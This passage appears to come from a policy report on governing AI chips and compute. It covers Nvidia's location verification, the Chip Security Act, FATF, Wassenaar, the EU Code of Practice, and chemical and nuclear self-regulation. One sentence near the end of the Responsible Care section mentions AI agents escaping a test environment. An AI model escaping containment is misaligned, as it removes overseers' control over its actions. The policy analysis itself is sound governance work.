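Fleet Intelligence uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are in an authorised place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TecnoAndroid explains that an open-source program installed by customers reads data from their servers and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The software can also confirm cryptographically that Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips are genuine, but not chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

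This kind of check needs no new hardware if the chips already have secure keys. The costs come from running trusted servers, maintaining the software and investigating chips that do not respond. The number of chips that Nvidia covers indicates how widely customers have installed its software, but TecnoAndroid notes that it does not indicate how well the software detects diversion.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

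The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills planned for the annual defence bill, would make checks on exported chips compulsory. Its final text was not public in early December, but *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga submitted in June, contains a full version.

The Act would give the Commerce Department a year from passage to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data centre chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether a chip had been illegally diverted to China or another country of concern. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

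Despite its name, the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. Commerce could choose among four kinds:

- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular statements from an American company, or another operator Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks based on signal delay
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from Microsoft about its own data centre in Malaysia but require location checks from a new company nearby.

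Commerce would also write the technical standard, after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Chip companies and outside experts could comment on it but would not have a vote. Commerce could adopt a method developed by industry if the method met the Act's requirements.

Unlike Nvidia, the Commerce Department could compel companies throughout the supply chain to provide information for a register of exported chips, their locations and their users. Failing to comply would violate the Export Control Reform Act and carry the same penalties as illegal exports. The government could therefore punish a distributor that had no contract with Nvidia.

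Congress has weakened the bill since 2025. The original Senate version required location verification for all covered chips within 180 days. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) extended the deadline to a year. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 made location checks only one of several options, but it still required companies to report chips whose location they could not confirm. Under Huizenga's June version, Commerce "may" include this reporting duty but does not have to.

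*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes the March version. It makes the good point that a company can prepare for inspections if they are regular rather than random, for example by setting up dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after the Act passes, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

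The bill's prospects improved during 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reports that in July supporters planned to add it to the Senate's defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that it was in the Senate version by November, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. After Senator Scott approved its inclusion on 3 December, Eastland expected the final defence package within days.

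### The dispute over mandatory mechanisms

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. An announcement by the company two and a half weeks later makes it hard to argue that tracking Nvidia's chips is impossible, though other chipmakers may have more work to do.

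The security objection is more serious. In August 2025, Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use a flaw in a tracking mechanism to locate or even disable chips in sensitive American systems.

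This criticism targeted an earlier Senate bill that called for the government to study ways of modifying chips' functions. Huizenga's version does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area, or any physical change to hardware for location checks. That removes much of the danger of someone disabling chips remotely, but hackers could still steal location data, as they could with Nvidia's voluntary system.

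Someone has to design and run the checks, and the choice affects both security and the range of chips they cover.

| | Vendor's own system | Open industry standard | Government mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Users and officials depend on a company that profits from sales | Outsiders can examine the design | Foreign buyers may fear American surveillance |
| Security risk | A flaw affects one company's customers | A shared flaw could affect several companies, but more experts can look for it | Depends on the method; site inspections add no software to the chip |
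| Rival chips | Not covered | Covered if their makers adopt the standard | Covered if American export law applies |
| Obligation to take part | Only for customers, by contract | None, unless a contract or law requires it | Legal penalties |

An open standard combined with a legal duty looks better than any of the three alone. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD could agree on how a chip identifies itself and let independent researchers test the method. Commerce could then accept the method under the Act and keep site inspections for operators that did not want the software. The government would not have to design the technology, and a company could not avoid the checks by leaving the standards group.

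No American standard or mandate would apply to Chinese chips sold in China. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The article, by a former congressman, argues that more restrictions could drive other countries to Chinese suppliers too. He recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts.

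The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the satellite rules made the products themselves harder to export, whereas a location check could make officials more willing to allow a sale. Under Huizenga's version, Commerce would recommend looser export rules for chips that have security mechanisms. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and other export powers have not solved the problem. Huawei's sales in China are also weak evidence of whether a data centre in Brazil would choose a slower chip to avoid a location check.

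### Contracts and the threat of law

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, but did not require foreign neoclouds to use it until 30 November. That was two weeks after the November rule on remote access and three days before Huang's public testimony, while Congress was negotiating the defence bill. The software had been ready for months, so the timing suggests that Nvidia was responding more to political pressure than to technical progress.

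Nvidia's position on legislation also changed. In July, it said the proposed Remote Access Security Act could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard. In its November announcement, it supported legislation to authorise the new rules on remote access. The reported refusal to sell to providers with mostly Chinese customers also appears connected to the Act. CNBC's sources said Nvidia had warned buyers in recent months that the Act could expose both them and Nvidia to legal action.

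Despite the timing, Nvidia might have acted without this pressure. It cut off Megaspeed in summer 2025, long before the hearings, though it already knew about the federal investigation. It also has its own reasons to prevent smuggling, since a scandal can damage its reputation and lead to stricter controls. But if Congress lost interest, Nvidia could drop the location requirement as easily as it introduced it, and it would have a reason to if a competitor sold chips without one.

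Supplier contracts have the advantage of speed. Commerce would have a year to issue its final rule, while Nvidia can change its terms before the next order. But Nvidia's requirement has no starting date, so nobody can say how much time it will save.

Contracts can also cover places that American law does not. A customer can agree to an inspection in Malaysia or Thailand without BIS having to claim authority over the building, though local law still applies. Nvidia could set conditions for data centres in the United States, which the November rule does not cover and the Chip Security Act would not either. Its refusal to supply providers with mostly Chinese customers, as reported, has no exception for American data centres, but the location requirement applies only to foreign neoclouds.

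Huang told the Senate that no company can stop smuggling alone, according to Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight", as Hendrix (2026) records in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. If the Chip Security Act passes, Commerce could accept Fleet Intelligence as a way to comply. Customers that tampered with the software could then face penalties under export law as well as lose their supplier.

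## International codes made binding by national law

Nvidia's contracts bind its customers, and American export law applies abroad to goods with an American connection, but neither makes another government regulate the companies on its own territory. A soft, or non-binding, international code can lead governments to do so. Once countries have agreed on a code, they write it into their own laws and review one another's results, and those that lag behind face consequences such as bad publicity or lost business.

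An international body needs no police or courts of its own because national regulators punish breaches of its rules. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) describes the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a body of 65 people, although its rules have changed banking law in most of the world.

### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The G7 countries and a few others set up FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It has about 40 members, but most other countries belong to regional bodies that apply the same standards. FATF (2026) puts the network at more than 200 jurisdictions.

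FATF's 40 recommendations call on countries to, among other things, make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes, require banks to identify their customers, and set up an office to receive reports of suspicious payments. The recommendations do not bind banks directly. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that American banks' duties come from American law, and that FATF does not expect them to apply stricter checks to every customer connected to a listed country.

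Roughly every ten years, experts from other governments carry out a "mutual evaluation" of each country. They grade its laws against each recommendation, then visit to judge how well the system works in practice. FATF's members discuss the report before adopting it. Powerful countries have to be evaluated too. In October 2026, the members adopted a report on the United States, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

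A country with too many failing grades gets some time to improve. If it does too little, FATF can put it on the "grey list" of countries that have committed to fixing serious weaknesses by agreed deadlines (FATF's *grey list*, 2026). Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco left the list on 30 October 2026, after they completed their action plans and inspectors visited. A separate blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks its members to take countermeasures against the first two.

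FATF took about 20 years to settle on this system. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, recount that in its early years the members could not even agree to publish a list of countries that were doing well. In 2000 and 2001, the members named two dozen countries as uncooperative, but the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) strongly criticised the process. The members suspended it after removing the last country in 2006. The present lists date from 2010.

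The grey list imposes no formal penalty, but Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks penalize listed countries. National laws require banks to look more closely at risky customers, and regulators fine banks that don't. Standard Chartered, for example, paid $1.1 billion for breaching money-laundering rules and sanctions. A bank in London may therefore delay payments from a listed country, charge more for them or stop handling them. Banks in the listed country lose business and press their own government to change the law. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that in the Philippines this pressure came largely from companies that handle remittances from Filipinos abroad.

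### The effect of listing on laws and capital

Morse's 2019 study found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. In her talk, she cited figures from her later book showing that about 20 countries had strong laws of this kind in 2009 and more than 100 had them about six years later. The figures also showed that almost all listed countries had adopted such a law within 60 months, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones.

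These figures probably overstate the effect of publicity alone. FATF lists countries because their laws are weak, agrees with them on which laws to pass, and takes them off the list once they pass them. Unlisted countries have no such plan. But some listed countries adopted comprehensive laws sooner than Germany and Brazil, which were unlisted, and that is hard to explain without the pressure of listing.

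The evidence that listing drives money away is less consistent. Morse compared quarterly bank flows from 2010 to 2015 and found that listing reduced the flow of foreign bank money into a country by around 15%. Her model could use only observations with complete data on every control variable, which left 10 of the 47 countries that FATF had listed in that period. The effect remained when Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the control variables for the same 10 countries, but disappeared when they added the other 37. They also found no effect on foreign portfolio investment, such as holdings of shares and bonds. However, without the control variables, their test cannot rule out that something else, such as an economic boom, hid the effect.

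Two later studies did find an effect. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, examined 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. It used lasso, a method that selects the most relevant control variables from many candidates, and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans fell by similar amounts.

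Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They tried to isolate the effect of the official announcement, since banks may react earlier, during the evaluation. Only 40% to 70% of the fall reversed after a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

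Both studies measure inflows against quarterly GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $100 billion, Kida and Paetzold's estimate would mean a loss of $7.6 billion, and Lagarda and Verastegui's a loss of $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion. Listing probably reduces inflows to some countries, but its average effect is uncertain. Banks also buy risk profiles of individual clients from specialised firms, which can make a list of countries less important to them. A government may still change its laws because it expects to lose money, even if most of the money would have stayed.

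### Laws passed and harm prevented

A country can have good laws against money laundering and still have a lot of it. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of countries comply or largely comply with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked files such as the Panama Papers showed that banks and law firms routinely worked with tax evaders and corrupt officials, and field experiments have found that banks often fail to screen customers properly. In October 2026, FATF's president said that in the least developed countries, 84% of the outcomes that evaluators assessed had received the lowest grade for effectiveness.

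The best-known estimate of the policy's effect on crime is from Pol (2020), who concluded in *Anti-money laundering* that it reduces criminals' finances by less than 0.1%. According to his figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion a year of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar recovered.

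Pol's figures are rough. The Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering* quotes his warning that the data are "poorly validated", and nobody can directly observe the total amount of criminal money. Seizure figures also leave out deterrence. If a drug dealer gives up a plan because no bank will take his cash, the authorities have nothing to seize. But deterrence would have to be very large to change the overall conclusion, and Pol's critics would need evidence for it.

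Terrorism is easier to measure, because researchers can count attacks. Morse said that attacks became fewer and less deadly in countries that adopted comprehensive laws against terrorist financing. She called this a correlation, because a government worried enough to pass such a law may also hire more police. Lagarda and Verastegui likewise cautioned that a fall in capital inflows does not indicate whether money laundering has fallen.

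The system also harms people who have done nothing wrong. When a bank withdraws from a fragile country, a family there may pay more to receive money from a relative abroad or lose access to the financial system. Morse also asks why a small country such as Fiji, if it has little financial crime, should have to adopt the same laws as a financial centre.

An international AI code could produce the same gap between laws and results. A visiting team could check within a day whether a country requires safety tests of frontier models, but it would need to repeat some of the tests to find out whether they catch dangerous models.

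### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. Thirty-three countries founded it in 1996 to replace a Cold War system that had kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. It now has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Russia and most of the EU, but not China or Taiwan.

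Members maintain one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods and technologies, such as lasers, machine tools and some computers. Experts from the member countries negotiate a technical threshold for each entry. Governments copy the lists into their own export laws, so manufacturers in Japan and Canada usually work from nearly identical definitions.

Each member decides for itself whether to license a sale. If Germany refuses to license the export of a sensitive machine tool, it informs the other members. Italy can still let an Italian company sell a similar tool to the same buyer, though it should tell the others. The arrangement has nothing like FATF's evaluations or grey list, so a member that copies the lists promptly but grants almost every licence faces no formal penalty.

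Members can also take years to copy an entry into national law. In 2013, they agreed to control products used to create or operate software that breaks into computers. The United States proposed a rule in 2015, but security researchers objected that it would stop them from sharing information about flaws across borders. Members narrowed the wording in 2017, and the United States did not issue its rule until October 2021. Consulting researchers earlier might have avoided some delay, but no one could have forced the American government to act sooner.

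The consensus rule lets Russia block new entries to the Wassenaar list. This has become a serious problem since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because many proposed controls cover technology that the Russian armed forces want. The United States wrote its own entry for AI chips, 3A090, alone rather than taking it from the Wassenaar list.

### Matching controls among like-minded countries

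In 2024, several members began adopting the same controls without waiting for Russia's agreement. Britain introduced controls on quantum computers and some semiconductor technologies in April, and countries such as France, Canada and Japan adopted similar ones. In September, the United States followed with a rule covering quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment, and the technology for making gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the most advanced chips.

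The American rule also rewards countries that adopt matching controls by letting companies send them many of the listed items without individual licences. A Canadian laboratory, for example, can buy American quantum equipment more easily because Canada controls the same equipment. In 2025 the EU added some of the blocked items to its common control list, which spared its smaller members from drafting their own.

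These controls are faster to adopt than changes to the Wassenaar list, and a single opponent cannot block them. But they work only among governments that already agree on the danger. No common body checks how each country applies them, and a new government can withdraw by changing its own law. They also leave the most disputed questions unresolved. For example, the Netherlands can agree with the United States on quantum computers and still oppose the MATCH Act's demands on ASML.

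### The EU Code of Practice

Codes usually come before the laws that make them binding, but the EU's AI Act first created legal duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and experts then wrote a voluntary code that explains how to fulfil them. Because the Act is an EU regulation, it applies directly in all 27 member countries, without each national parliament having to pass it.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment on the drafts. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission and the member countries then approved the code as adequate.

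The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that follows this chapter must write a safety framework, test its models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. It must usually bring in outside evaluators. If it learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to send a first report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

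About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not among these first signatories either. All of these companies must obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, even if they reject the code, whereas a company that stays out of the Frontier Model Forum has no equivalent duties.

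Signing mainly makes it easier to prove compliance. A signatory can point to the code's measures, and the Commission focuses on checking whether the company follows them. Other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate and can expect more questions. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. It promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith.

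These benefits are modest compared with the protection from lawsuits that Dean Ball proposed, but people harmed by a signatory keep their legal claims. The Commission can also make a code generally valid throughout the EU. If the experts had failed to produce an adequate code, the Commission could have written common rules itself. This gave companies a reason to help draft the code, since they might have liked the Commission's version less.

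### Late standards and early enforcement

Harmonised standards offer a stronger legal benefit than the code. When a company follows one, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. This presumption applies only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards at the Commission's request. National standards organisations send the experts, many of whom work for companies that will have to comply.

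In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. The standards, which cover subjects including risk management, data quality and human oversight, were due by the end of April 2025. In October 2025, the two bodies were still drafting them and hoped to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026, about 20 months late. To save time, they decided to let small groups of experts finish delayed drafts and to publish some standards without a final vote.

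Members disagreed on many points, and the law was still changing when they began. The delay led companies to argue that they could not prepare for requirements whose details did not exist. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The EU has since postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. A government that relies on a private standard to explain its law can therefore lose control of when that law takes effect.

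The duties for general-purpose models did not depend on these standards and began on schedule in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

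No fine under these powers appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be, because cases can take years. Under the EU's law on online platforms, it opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. The Commission can obtain changes earlier by asking for information or threatening an order, but outsiders may not hear about such exchanges. A developer that releases several models a year could replace a model under investigation before the case ends.

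### Certifying countries and withholding chips

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a global version of this approach in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulation met them. It would examine governments, which would in turn supervise companies. In Brazil, for example, its auditors would check whether the Brazilian regulator could detect and stop a dangerous training run.

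Certified countries would then use trade to put pressure on uncertified ones. They could refuse to import goods those countries had made with the help of AI, and refuse to export AI chips and other specialised inputs to them. The plan is modeled partly on FATF and on the United Nations bodies for aviation and shipping.

American aviation officials already use a similar sanction. They assess whether other countries supervise their airlines according to international standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. Mexico lost its passing rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law and strengthening its regulator. The sanction hurt because Mexican airlines wanted to expand in the American market and had no good substitute for it.

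| Step | FATF | Wassenaar Arrangement | EU rules for general-purpose AI | Trager and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | Member governments | Member governments, by consensus | EU lawmakers, with details from experts | A new international body |
| Making it binding | National law | National export law | EU law that applies directly | National law |
| Checking | Evaluation by other countries | Exchange of information | The Commission | Audit of each country's regulation |
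| Price of failure | Listing and wary banks | No formal price | Fines and orders against companies | Loss of chips and export markets |

Belfield developed the part about chips in 2024. An International AI Agency would help countries benefit from AI and would monitor their safeguards, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulatory system. Belfield would begin with a register that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits and security features in the chips, and only later make imports depend on certification.

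He also describes how auditors might detect a secret training run. They would send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was calculating, which should make companies less reluctant to take part.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter system that could halt all training above a certain amount of compute. It draws on money-laundering rules and arms control, and would combine customer checks with limits on chip production and on what the hardware can do. During a pause, even the best-regulated country would have to stop at the limit, whereas the certification plans let a country that regulates well keep training larger models. A panel of experts would revise the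 limit as better algorithms made it possible to train dangerous models with less compute.

### Objections to certification

Withholding chips works more slowly than cutting off payments. A bank in a listed country needs its foreign partners every day, whereas a data centre that already has its chips can run them for years. A country that loses its certificate can still use its existing advanced chips to run current models or train new ones of the same size. But if the compute used to train frontier models doubles every six months, a developer there would need four times as much after a year to keep up. The sanction would therefore do more to keep a country from staying at the frontier than to prevent it from misusing what it already has.

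The countries that matter most are also the hardest to punish. The United States had no federal law requiring safety tests of frontier models in early December 2026, so it might fail a strict evaluation, but it controls the chip exports that the system is supposed to rely on for enforcement. China already faces American export controls and is building its own chip industry, so it would have little reason to change its laws for a certificate unless it expected real access to foreign chips in return. The United States has approved chip sales to China without any condition on the safety of Chinese models, which shows how easily commercial or diplomatic aims could displace the certification requirement.

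Supporters can reply that few governments would have to cooperate. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control most of the important steps in the supply chain, so they could start without the consent of other countries. Money laundering is harder to control this way because a criminal can look for a bank almost anywhere. But the dispute over the MATCH Act shows that even these few governments disagree about when to give up sales. A small group of suppliers would also struggle to persuade everyone else that its standards were fair.

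Many countries have no frontier developers and little prospect of getting any. If they needed a complete licensing system to import chips for hospitals and universities, they would pay to prevent a danger they do not create. The certifying body could ask less of them, for instance only that they track large data centres and prevent chips from being resold. FATF has moved in this direction. In October 2026 its members agreed on more support for countries with limited capacity, in proportion to the risks they face, but left the standards themselves unchanged.

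The proposed ban on imports would be harder to apply than the ban on chips. Customs officers can recognise a server, but they can't tell whether engineers used an AI model to design a car's brakes. A broad ban could cover almost everything a modern economy produces, and the exporting country could challenge it under world trade rules, which restrict discrimination between trading partners. Governments might defend the ban as necessary for national security, but that argument would be more convincing for chips than for cars.

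The certifying body would also need a decision rule that did not let a failing country or its allies block the result. Under a consensus rule like Wassenaar's, a single ally could do so. Majority voting would avoid this, but countries could simply vote for their allies. Published criteria and evaluators from several regions would make such votes harder to defend, though governments that supply the chips could still ignore a result they disliked.

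## The record of safety regimes run by industry

Companies can also write safety rules for one another and apply them across borders without waiting for governments, but they seldom do so unprompted. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that these codes arose only in industries that the public and the government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. AI developers came close to that position after the incidents of summer 2026. The chemical, nuclear power and synthetic DNA industries reached it years earlier, and the results of their self-regulation varied widely.

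### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

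The codes prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or just by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

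King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the glove was enough. They used the emissions that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency, which gave them 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 members among these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured the gap:

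relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

If paint factories with 200 workers typically emit 100 units and one of them emits 130, its score is 30 (before an adjustment that makes scores comparable across branches of industry). A positive score means a plant is dirtier than others like it.

Companies with high scores, companies in dirtier branches of the industry, large companies and famous brands were all more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Famous companies have reputations to protect, and dirty companies may want to look like the rest of the industry, because after a spill they can tell a court that they followed its accepted practices. An association that never expels anyone offers this protection without making its members pollute less.

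The data only partly support the usual explanation that weak sanctions attract poor performers. Companies already in the association had to adopt the programme in 1989, so they had not necessarily joined for the protection it offered. King and Lenox also found little difference between existing members and the companies that joined or left after 1990. The weak sanctions may have mattered more in letting polluters stay than in attracting them.

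Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies changed their membership. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction without having done better than its rivals.

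Companies may join because they expect trouble cutting pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this distortion in a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for pressures that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect the plant in question. Suppose officials in New Jersey press a company to clean up its plant there. Joining now requires less extra effort, and if the company joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nobody has put pressure on that plant.

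On this basis, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled nearly four years of reductions. The estimate would be unreliable if companies moved cleaner technology between their plants. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which covered fewer plants, found smaller increases, and only in some versions of the calculation. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither study found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

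The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100. The results probably differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies may have used the association's advice where it saved them money. AI developers could likewise be quick to adopt shared advice on keeping agents inside a test environment, since an escape exposes them to lawsuits, and slower to adopt costly safeguards against harm to strangers.

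### What outside certification changed

The association responded to the criticism. By October 2002, it had replaced the codes with a single management system and added a security programme with outside verification, its vice president told the Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed a certificate from independent auditors, who visited its headquarters and some of its plants. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King credited the industry with also creating a way to discipline members and thought the reforms were having a positive effect.

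Later studies with more years of data do not confirm this for certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at member plants after 2005 with the change elsewhere in the industry and found no discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. These results cannot rule out a small benefit, but they do not support the idea that certification repaired the programme.

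The auditors of the chemical companies certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but not that its emissions had reached any particular level. The auditors in the Gujarat trial measured chimney emissions and reported them to a regulator. An audit of an AI developer's internal controls could have the same weakness as the chemical certificates if nobody outside the company repeats the developer's tests.

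### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American nuclear operators had a stronger reason to watch one another. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they feared that another accident anywhere in the country could close every plant. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which takes its title from the operators' shared fate, is a detailed and largely favourable account of INPO.

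Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). In 2007, INPO had 27 members, about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million, most of it from dues. That comes to about $3 million per member, as much as the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025.

INPO's inspectors include engineers and managers on loan from other utilities, which lent it more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The teams judge a plant by INPO's own objectives, which often go beyond the legal requirements, and give it an overall numerical grade. At a yearly conference, chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. Rees considers embarrassment in front of peers one of the main reasons executives acted on the inspection reports. The public does not see the grades, which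 makes plant staff more willing to admit problems but leaves outsiders unable to check INPO's work.

If a utility ignores a serious finding, INPO's head raises it with the chief executive and then with the board of directors. As a last step INPO can suspend the utility's membership, which it had never done by 2007. INPO expects that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, can read INPO's reports on its members. Federal rules require reactor owners to insure against the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a reactor after an accident, so INPO's harshest penalty gets much of its force from the conditions of a government licence.

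Plants improved greatly in INPO's first 28 years. In the early 1980s, a typical reactor produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91%, and most plants had none of these shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels. These are INPO's own figures, and they do not separate its influence from the effects of new federal rules, better equipment and the money a utility saves when its reactor keeps running.

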